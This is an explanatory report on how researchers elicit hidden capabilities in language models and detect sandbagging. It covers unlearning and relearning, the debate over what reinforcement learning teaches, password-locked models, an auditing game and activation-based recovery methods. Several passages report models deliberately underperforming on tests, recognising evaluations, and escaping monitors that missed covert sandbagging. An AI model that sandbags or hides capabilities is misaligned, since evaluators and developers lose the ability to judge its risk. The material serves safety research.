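### Four criteria

Suppose a model scores zero at multiplying three-digit numbers, and a tester fine-tunes it on worked examples until it gets nearly every product right. Four kinds of evidence might suggest that the model could already multiply before the fine-tuning: it needed few examples, it solved problems unlike those it trained on, it learned faster than a comparable model without the ability, or the training data contained no new information.

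If ten examples are enough, the model can hardly have learned to multiply from them. More likely, the examples showed it which of its existing abilities the tester wanted it to use. Donoway and colleagues note that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and one example may be enough to show which kind is wanted. If 1,024 candidate rules each predict a different answer to a question, a single worked example eliminates all but one of them, which resolves log₂(1,024) = 10 bits of uncertainty. But a few examples can also teach something simple. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* guesses that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could learn to behave harmfully whenever "2024" appears in its prompt. The number of examples is therefore informative only when compared with the number needed to teach the skill from scratch.

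To test for transfer, the tester could train the model to multiply three-digit numbers and then give it word problems that require multiplying five-digit ones. Success would rule out memorised products, but the training could still have taught the model a general method. The small networks described earlier started with random weights and learned a method for modular addition that worked on new sums.

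Comparing the model with a similar one known to lack the ability helps show whether training revealed the ability or taught it. If the original model needs 50 training examples and the comparison model needs 5,000, the original already had something useful for the task, but it may have had only part of the ability. For example, a model that can add and has memorised the multiplication table will learn long multiplication quickly, even if it could never do it before.

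The criterion of no new information works best for facts. A tester could train a model on the birth dates of 500 minor politicians and ask for those of 500 others. The training data doesn't reveal the second set, so if the model gets those dates right, they were already in its weights. The criterion is harder to apply to skills, because a worked multiplication also demonstrates the method. Reinforcement learning can do without worked examples, and a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right carries at most one bit, but 100,000 rewarded attempts could carry up to 100,000 bits, which is enough to teach the model something.

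### Relearning after unlearning

Researchers have used the same logic to check unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model, such as knowledge useful for making weapons. After unlearning, a model usually fails questions on the subject, but the failures don't show whether the knowledge is gone or suppressed.

In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had undergone unlearning, fine-tuned them on some of the supposedly removed facts, and tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first set. With the unlearning methods of the time, the models regained 88% of their original accuracy on facts learned in pre-training. The fine-tuning data did not contain the tested answers, so most of the knowledge must have survived unlearning. Deeb and Roger also warned that tests may overestimate how robust unlearning is when researchers add the facts by fine-tuning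 before trying to remove them.

Another group, led by Jakub Łucki, found that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples could restore most of the hazardous abilities that a well-known unlearning method had seemed to remove. Since ten unrelated examples can't teach a model biology, the fine-tuning must have revealed knowledge the model still had.

In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the pre-training data, so their models never acquired the knowledge. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pre-training. This comparison, which the third criterion calls for, supports the view that unlearning mostly hides knowledge.

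### Measuring how much training adds

Donoway and colleagues turn the intuition about few examples into a quantity, excess description length (EDL):

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th example just before it trains on that example, and L is the final model's average loss on new examples. EDL sums ℓᵢ − L over the training examples to estimate how much generally useful information the model absorbed.

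Two models might each train on 100 examples and improve from a loss of 5 bits per answer to 1 bit. If the first model's loss drops to 1 bit right after the first example, its losses add up to 5 + 99 = 104 bits, and its EDL is 104 − 100 = 4 bits. If the second improves steadily, with an average loss of 3 bits, its EDL is 300 − 100 = 200 bits. Both end with the same loss, but the first pattern suggests elicitation and the second suggests teaching.

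If the labels are random, the EDL should be about zero, since memorising them doesn't help with new examples. According to Donoway and colleagues, when training teaches a model new concepts, the information gained per example can rise as the model approaches full coverage of those concepts and fall afterwards. If a task involves 50 separate concepts and each training example covers one at random, a model will need about 225 examples on average to see every concept at least once.

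Answer format complicates the measurement because a model that must write "The answer is X" may quickly absorb a lot of information about the format before it learns anything about the subject. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself. EDL also depends on the training procedure, and a poorly chosen procedure could make elicitation look like teaching.

*Bits That Count* applied the measure to several model families on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level, and sometimes took only a single example. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model had relevant prior knowledge.

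*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limited how many weights training could change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed as much as 50% of the gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 weights can store about as much as two sentences of plain text. That is too little for a complicated skill, but it may be enough for an answer format, and learning the format could account for part of the improvement.

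### When training fails to bring out an ability

Training can also fail to bring out an ability a model has. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model examples of good answers and adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. This works only if the examples are at least as good as what the model could do by itself. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training such an agent to imitate people might make it worse. Good examples are also expensive, and a handful may not be enough. Finally, a model might acquire some skills while working on a very long task, in ways that training on examples can't reproduce.

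Training on tasks that closely resemble the test may teach the model the ability being tested, but training on tasks that differ too much from the test may fail to bring out an ability the model already has.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need model answers, but it needs a reward that distinguishes better attempts from worse ones. If graders can't recognise good work, the model may learn to exploit their mistakes. The model must also succeed sometimes during training. Suppose it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the developer samples eight. More than 99% of the time, all eight fail, leaving no success to reinforce. A model could also deliberately avoid promising strategies so that training never rewards them.

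Experimenters can test a training method on models whose hidden abilities they already know about. For example, in *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to reveal an ability only when given a password.

#### Worst-case fine-tuning

For some decisions, it doesn't matter whether training reveals an ability or teaches it. Anyone can fine-tune a model with published weights, so a developer needs to know how capable others could make it. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. They raised the best biology performance available from open-weight models at most slightly. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to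 release the models.

The results are more useful than a test of the untrained models would have been, but they cover only the training methods OpenAI tried.

### Abilities that appear before prompts can show them

A more direct way to find out when a model acquires an ability is to watch it during training. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, did this with small models that generate images. The models trained on 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles. They were tested on producing a small blue circle, which none of them had seen. A separate program judged the size and colour of each result.

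With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs began to succeed almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did. The researchers then tried two other methods on saved copies of the models from earlier in training. They added or subtracted the components of the model's internal vectors that represented particular concepts, or they exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Both worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps.

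The same interventions failed on copies from before that point, which suggests that the interventions did not supply the ability themselves. In another check, the researchers took the part that processes prompts from a fully trained model and put it into earlier copies. Copies from around 6,000 steps onward also succeeded with this change. The later training therefore seems mainly to have connected the prompt to an ability that the model already had.

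The delay can be much longer. A model trained on photographs of celebrities still failed to produce women with hats from ordinary prompts after 2 million steps, although internal interventions could make it do so from about 500,000 steps. When the researchers hid the colour word in half of the relevant training prompts, exaggerated prompts worked after about 1,000 steps, but ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps.

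Park and colleagues suggest that generative models in general acquire hidden abilities suddenly. Their evidence comes mostly from experiments with simple shapes, and large language models may learn differently. But the experiments show that ordinary prompts can fail to elicit an ability for a long time, or indefinitely, even when no one has trained the model to hide it.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

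For language models, the main argument over whether training reveals or teaches abilities concerns reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, the method used to train reasoning models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared the pass@k scores of base models and versions trained this way, for small and large numbers of attempts, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

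The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them as attempts increased. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

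A simple case shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 2% of attempts. Training raises this to 90% on six of them and lowers it to zero on the other four. Then pass@1 rises from 2% to 54%, but pass@256 falls from about 99% to 60%.

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and doesn't add new ways of reasoning. On a hard mathematics competition, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned low perplexity to the trained model's answers, although this check covered only two problems. By contrast, training on a stronger model's written reasoning raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts, so the same test could detect when training taught a model something new.

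Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain how making existing answers more likely can produce such large gains. Many developers penalise a model for moving away from its base version. The ideal result of such training is

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where p(y) is the base model's probability of giving answer y, R(y) is the reward, q(y) is the new probability and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose correct answers have a total probability of 0.1% and earn a reward of 1, while all others earn 0. With β = 0.1, the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability rises to 96%. With β = 0.5, it rises only to 0.7%. Neither result requires an answer that the base model could not have produced.

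#### Evidence for new abilities

Later studies found gains that are harder to explain in this way. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a trillion weights and tracked pass@1024, which rose early in training and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe a phase of discovery followed by one of sharpening. But they also call the discovered patterns "dormant" and regard pre-training as a rigid upper limit, so they don't firmly claim that the training taught the model new capabilities.

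Experiments in small artificial worlds allow firmer conclusions because the researchers know what the model saw in pre-training. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a model first learned to rewrite strings of symbols using simple rules. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, it solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues likewise report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models acquire new skills by combining old ones.

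Models can combine skills in this way only under certain conditions. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that a small Llama model scored 36.9% on a zero-shot test if it learned the component skills before reinforcement learning, but 10.5% if it was fine-tuned directly on combined problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed at problems requiring both, and scored close to zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

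Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, looked at what changed inside the solutions. Their problems used modular arithmetic with scrambled names for the numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a small model to work forwards, backwards, or either way at random. Each copy got about 80% right on problems with two to five steps.

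The copies' scores then diverged during reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps. The copy that had learned only the forwards method levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only copy at about 50%, while the copy that had learned both reached at least 95%. That copy had learned which method suited which problem, and had also become more accurate with each method. No copy developed a method it had not seen. These were short training runs on a model with 1.5 billion weights, so the result doesn't rule out larger runs producing new methods.

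The two sides sometimes describe the same change differently. A model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the problem 36% of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues would count this as improving an existing method, whereas *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* counts such a complete solution as a new capability built from solvable parts.

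A model can't learn this from 20-step problems alone, because it would almost never earn a reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this lack of successes as the reason standard training stays within the base model's limits. It proposes a curriculum, which orders the training problems so that the model can build up to hard ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, suggests that training mostly improves reliability on tasks the base model can already do, but may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of its ability.

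#### Drawing reasoning out of a base model

If the abilities are already in the base model, researchers should be able to elicit them without reinforcement learning. One method, Karan and Du's power sampling, makes likely answers more likely by raising the probability of each whole answer to a power and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a power of 4 changes them to about 0.84 and 0.16. Karan and Du reported results close to those of reinforcement learning on a standard mathematics benchmark.

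*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller gains. On that benchmark, power sampling raised the score of a base model with 4 billion weights from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained version of the model scored 84.4%. On harder problems from the AIME competition, power sampling gave no consistent improvement.

They then let the trained model intervene in the base model's answers. Wherever the two models disagreed about the best next token, the trained model chose it, and the base model wrote everything else. These are the results on 120 AIME problems:

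| Method | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, using the base model's own top choice at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| Trained model's choice at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

Starting with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain. This is a good example of elicitation because the word contains no mathematics. Taking about 4% of tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5%, but this is weaker evidence about the base model. At an average of 6,217 tokens per answer, 4% is roughly 250 decisions made by the trained model. The base model could evidently write most of a good solution, but it could not reliably make those decisions alone. This fits a finding by Venhoff and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, that reasoning models mainly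 learn when to use kinds of reasoning that base models already have.

#### How much of the dispute is about pass@k

As with multiple-choice questions, guessing can inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time at k = 1,024. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind rare correct answers. They looked at 25 very hard problems from an easier benchmark that the base model had answered correctly, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing rarely passes all the tests.

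A failure to find a solution is also inconclusive. If a model fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, so a problem that seems newly solvable after training may have been solvable before, but only very rarely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the base model could solve all of them when given 64 attempts at each. It also found that short training mostly improved formatting, while much longer training raised accuracy under lenient scoring from 30.0% to 40.8%.

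Pass@k also depends on variety, because a trained model that keeps trying the same approach gains little from extra attempts, even if it has lost no knowledge. Zhang and colleagues' mixed system kept more of the base model's variety and solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Some abilities don't show up in pass@k at all. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, analysed the structure of solutions to a number puzzle and found that training carried over to structures the model had not practised.

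Much of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. Li and Liu define elicitation as making behaviour within a model's practical reach more likely, and creation as extending that reach. But reach depends on how many attempts are allowed and whether anyone can check them, as in the earlier case of a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. A base model like that usually lacks the capability as defined here, and training supplies it. Yue and colleagues' results are compatible with that, and are evidence that the ingredients were already present, which matters for estimating how easily others could draw the ability out.

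In artificial worlds with known training data, training can apparently produce solutions that the base model would not find at any realistic budget. Outsiders usually can't check whether this is also true of large commercial models, because they have neither the base model nor the training data.

### Eliciting what people cannot check

All these methods need correct answers, good examples or a reliable reward. For some tasks, people can't supply any of these, because the model may know more than they do. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) proposed letting the model produce its own training labels.

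Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of labels that fit together. Suppose the task is to mark solutions to mathematics problems as true or false. The procedure starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels. It favours sets in which the model can predict each label from the others, and penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as true. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the final labels.

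The method worked about as well as training on the correct labels on tests of mathematics and common misconceptions, and it beat training on labels from paid workers at judging which of two responses was more helpful. Because no person supplied the answers, the method comes close to meeting the criterion of no new information, and its success is good evidence that the models already had the relevant knowledge.

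But a set of labels that records what most people believe, or which answers sound confident, may fit together just as well as a set that records what is true. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that the method finds only concepts already prominent in the model. When they invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method failed to find it.

In 2026, a group including Callum Canavan and Fabien Roger questioned how much the search for coherence contributed. They found that just showing a base model examples with random labels achieved much of the improvement, probably because the examples conveyed the format of the task. They also argued that the usual test datasets are too favourable, because truth is often the most prominent difference between the examples, true and false cases are evenly balanced, and the model can work out every answer. Methods of this type became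 less reliable on datasets without these advantages. Tasks that people can't check may well lack them too, and nobody would have the correct labels needed to notice if the methods failed.

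## Deliberate underperformance and models with known hidden abilities

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately underperforms on a test and so conceals its true capability, rather than failing because of a token limit or an awkward answer format. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes sandbagging as strategic and dependent on context, so a sandbagging model would do better on the same task in another setting.

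Suppose a model gets 40% on a biology test. If it refused some questions, the transcripts will usually show this. If it made little effort or was poorly prompted, a higher reasoning setting or a better prompt should raise the score. Neither change will help much if the model lacks the skill, but the same may be true if it is sandbagging. The wrong answers can also be identical in both cases. The underlying difficulty, according to *Propensities Please* (2026), is that sandbagging means performing below the model's actual capability, which the tester may not know.

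Refusals are the easiest form of deliberate underperformance to identify. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of 60 questions on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats. Astra scored 63%, while experts scored 80%. When OpenAI counted all 16 of Astra's refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, its score rose to 90%. The adjusted score is an upper bound, because Astra might have got some of those questions wrong if it had tried.

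### What models do when asked, or given a reason

Current models can underperform on request, but how well they do so depends on the task. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge useful for making weapons, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol also complied on WMDP, but it did as well as usual on a programming benchmark when given the same instruction. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models wrote that they intended to underperform and then produced correct code.

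Neuropsychologists use multiple-choice questions to test whether people are faking cognitive problems. Someone who doesn't know the answers scores near chance, so a score far below chance suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. Someone guessing on 100 four-option questions gets 10 or fewer right only about once in 7,000 tests. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models that had been told to underperform. They mostly favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. One of them, Llama-3-8B, chose E or F 58% of the time, according to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). If the correct answers are spread evenly over the positions, this produces a score near chance, as ignorance would. The test would also have missed Astra, whose score of 68.9%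 is far above chance.

Models have also underperformed when a test gave them a reason to. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, by Apollo Research, reports that GPT-5 sandbagged in some tests to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Goals that the testers wrote into the model's standing instructions strongly influenced this behaviour, so the tests show what a model may do when given a goal, not how often it would adopt one by itself. In the test in *Propensities Please*, a note says that the model has answered ten questions correctly and that models with more than ten correct answers will have capabilities removed. But the instructions also tell the model to underperform covertly, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the note from that of the instructions.

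To underperform only on tests, a model has to recognise them. Apollo Research also examined Astra before its release. In scenarios designed to provoke deception or sabotage, Astra's written reasoning included mentions of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the very high setting. In OpenAI's simulation of ordinary programming work, the rate for Astra was 9.6%. These figures exclude cases where a model recognised a test but didn't write that down. They also don't show that Astra changed its answers, but Apollo Research concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

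There is much less evidence of unprompted sandbagging. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no instances. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the monitoring was to detect sandbagging. OpenAI's monitors missed most of Astra's sandbagging when testers had told the model to hide it, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging by the model. Astra is a different company's model and was acting on instructions, but this result is a reason not to put much weight on monitoring that finds no sandbagging.

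### Why researchers lock models on purpose

If a new elicitation method raises a model's score from 40% to 60%, nobody knows whether the model could have reached 90%. Researchers get around this with password-locked models, which they train to underperform unless the prompt contains a password. The score with the password shows how much ability is hidden, so they can calculate how much of it a method recovers without the password:

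share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a password-locked model scores 20% without the password, 70% with it, and 60% after elicitation, then elicitation has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden percentage points, or 80%.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, locked models with about 7 billion weights on programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions. They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers (demonstrations) without using the password. A single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while the multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. A long answer carries more information and is harder to memorise than a choice between four options, which carries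 at most two bits.

With lower-quality demonstrations from a weaker model, performance stayed well below the level reached with the password, however many demonstrations the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this result weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject on which the model had never been locked did little. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

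#### *The Elicitation Game*

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues used locked models to compare prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations. They also built a harder set of "circuit-broken" models, whose extra training disrupts their internal states when the password is missing. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities, but steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

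Niyigaba and colleagues got a different ranking on models from the same study:

| Model | Five worked examples in the prompt | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8% | 28.2% |
| Password-locked, instruction-tuned | 51.4% | 17.8% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8% | 58.4% |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned | 28.1% | 29.4% |

Fine-tuning may have worked poorly on the password-locked models because of the demonstrations used. Niyigaba and colleagues took theirs from a general-knowledge benchmark, whereas the locks covered hazardous subjects. Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of demonstrations for multiple-choice questions. Results also varied a lot between fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning seems to be dependable only with enough demonstrations of the right kind.

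### The auditing game

The researchers in these experiments knew which models were locked, but an auditor wouldn't. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and chose tests of reasoning, programming, hacking, science and tic-tac-toe. Some models, including honest ones, had odd but harmless habits that might look suspicious. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

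The blue team had 160 person-hours for a first phase, in which it could not train the models, and 80 for a second, in which it could. To classify a model correctly, it had to give a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and an honest model at most 50%. It got one model right in the first phase and two in the second:

| Model | What it was | Probability without training | Probability with training |
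|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Maple | Honest | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Yew | Honest | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

Without training the models, the blue team relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. It concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Probes trained to detect deception in a model's activations flagged Cedar, but they also gave false alarms on other models, and the team didn't trust them. The probabilities the team reported are probably more extreme than its real beliefs, since the rules rewarded confidence.

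Auditors' conclusions can depend heavily on how well they expect a model to perform. Yew was a copy of the small, honest model that the blue team was using for comparison, but it had been padded to look larger. The team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better, so it mistook ordinary errors for deliberate ones.

In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned models on a single correct demonstration of a test, written by Claude Opus. This raised Cedar's scores above the levels it reached with its password, which exposed it as a sandbagger. The team ran out of time before it could do the same for the hacking test, the only one on which Oak sandbagged. The researchers tried it after the game, when everyone knew Oak was a sandbagger, and one demonstration raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, fully recovering its hidden performance. With one blue team and so few models, the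 game can't provide reliable detection rates.

### Why recovery is easier than detection

A developer who only wants to remove sandbagging can train every model on the tested tasks, since improving an honest model does no harm. But an auditor trying to detect sandbagging has to distinguish recovered ability from the gains that training produces in honest models, and in the game these two kinds of improvement overlapped. One demonstration raised honest Baobab's science score by 10 points, and the small comparison model gained 10 points on a reasoning test. At tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves. The blue team also kept whichever stage of training gave the best test score, which would inflate some gains by chance.

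The size of a gain can also mislead. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, while training raised it by about 35. Most of the gain from training must therefore have come from something other than removing the lock, such as eliciting an ability that the password didn't bring out, or new learning.

False alarms matter more when sandbagging is rare. Suppose that 1 model in 100 sandbags, and that training raises the scores of every sandbagger and 20% of the other models by at least 10 points. Out of 100 models, about 21 would gain that much, but only one of them would be a sandbagger.

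Taylor and colleagues hoped that training on one test might reveal sandbagging on another. This worked for Cedar, whose hacking score rose by 17 points after it trained on a science question. But Oak's hacking score did not rise after it trained on other tests, and the blue team wrongly became less suspicious of it. Oak's result fits Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that demonstrations from outside the locked subjects do little to unlock them. Even a gain on another test would not have proved sandbagging, since a programming demonstration raised the honest comparison model's reasoning score by 10 points.

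Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests cut refusals almost to zero, but neither sandbagger's scores improved, so whatever held them back was separate from refusal.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the tested tasks even if they don't suspect sandbagging. This requires correct demonstrations, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. Training also gives the developer a better estimate of what the model can do, but doesn't show whether it had been sandbagging, which matters when deciding how far to trust the model on untested tasks.

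### Recovering abilities through internal states

Le and colleagues questioned the verdict that steering fails. Their method, reference-grafting, compares a model's activations when it answers honestly with its activations when it sandbags. The difference between the averages gives a direction, v, along which the two states lie apart. At a few selected layers of the network, the method then replaces the activations h with

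h − (h · v)v + tv

Here v has length 1, so h · v is the component of h along v. The formula replaces that component with t, the value typical of honest answers. Ordinary steering instead adds the same amount to every activation, regardless of its starting value.

In one small model, the locked state lay at −28 along this direction and the unlocked state at +68. As the researchers increased the value, accuracy stayed low until it jumped near +31, about 61% of the way. Setting the component to zero, a common way of disabling a feature, covers only 29% of the distance and recovered little accuracy. Le and colleagues think steering failed in earlier work for a similar reason.

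They tested reference-grafting on multiple-choice questions with eleven locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. It recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance on average, about as much as fine-tuning did. Changing the activations along a random direction recovered almost nothing. On two of Hofstätter and colleagues' own locked models, reference-grafting recovered 99% and 94%, but on a third only 44%. It also worked on code in three models built for programming, but recovered only 39% in a general-purpose one. It mostly failed on circuit-broken models. In one of them, it seemed to recover 89% when the researchers scored only the chosen answer, but much of the text the model then wrote was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers lowered the figure to 35%.

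The comparison with fine-tuning overstates the method's usefulness to auditors, because the honest activations came from running the locked models with their passwords, which an auditor facing an unknown model wouldn't have. With the passwords, two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged answers were enough, and they didn't have to come from the tested subject. A direction found with school science questions unlocked hazardous biology. Without a password, the researchers recovered only about 28%. A direction taken from a model told to sandbag also didn't work on one trained to sandbag, so auditors can't simply tell a model to sandbag and reuse the direction they find.

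Niyigaba and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. They measured how strongly the activity of each pair of heads varied together, grouped heads that were closely linked, and compared each model answering honestly with the same model told to sandbag. Links within groups weakened under sandbagging in all 16 comparisons, which covered four models and four ways of forming the groups. Switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered part of the hidden ability, and more of it than switching off the same number of random heads did on average. It lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

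A stronger version adjusts those heads by training on correct demonstrations. When Mistral-24B was told to sandbag, this method raised its accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 24% to 71%. Full fine-tuning reached 68%, and its results varied more between runs. On the two password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, the method reached about 52%, which was far better than fine-tuning in the same study but no better overall than putting five worked examples in the prompt. Like reference-grafting, the method requires access to a model's internals. The researchers also had to know how to make the model behave honestly and how to make it sandbag.

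### How far locked models resemble real sandbaggers

A locked model follows a simple rule that its makers trained into it, whereas a model that underperformed for reasons of its own might decide case by case what to hide, in ways that could depend on the context and be complicated. Locking may also make the hidden ability unusually easy to recover, probably because Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do the tasks well when given the password. In their experiment with tiny models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those locked by later fine-tuning, though the numbers were still small.

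Le and colleagues came somewhat closer to the natural case by training models with reinforcement learning to give wrong answers whenever the prompt indicated an evaluation. They used no fixed password, and the wording of the cue changed between training and testing. Reference-grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the hidden performance in three model families. When a model wrote out its answers instead of picking an option, the method failed in three of four runs. The researchers still chose what the model would hide and when, and it is unknown whether the method would work on sandbagging that arose on its own.

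Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that underperforms for its own reasons could perform well on tasks it recognised as training and keep underperforming elsewhere. Success on the training tasks would then be little evidence of how it performs on others. A password-locked model has no goal to protect, so experiments with such models don't test for this.

The artificial models may be harder to detect than real sandbagging models. The red team trained Cedar and Oak to underperform without reasoning about it, so their transcripts contained no plan to find. A model that had to work out when and how to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, if it couldn't control what it wrote there. The blue team's poor results may therefore overstate how hard it would be to catch such a model today. Recovering the abilities it was hiding, however, may be harder than the success of a single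 demonstration suggests.

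## Arguing that a model lacks a capability

A developer that wants to release a powerful model without special safeguards usually has to argue that the model can't do certain dangerous things. This is an inability argument, an argument from test results that a model can't do something. Claims about how a model will behave can also depend on such an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own goals, and it begins with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (things they can do in secret).

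An inability argument about a dangerous task needs four premises:

1. The test tasks are no harder than the real task, or they cover steps that the real task can't do without.
2. The testers elicited the model's abilities at least as well as anyone will in actual use.
3. The model was not sandbagging.
4. The results carry over to the real setting, with a margin for error.

If all four premises are true, the model can't do the real task in that setting. If the premises are independent and an evaluator is 90% sure of each, the evaluator can be only 66% sure that all four are true (0.9^4). If a premise is false, the conclusion may still be true, but the tests give less reason to believe it.

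### Choosing a proxy task

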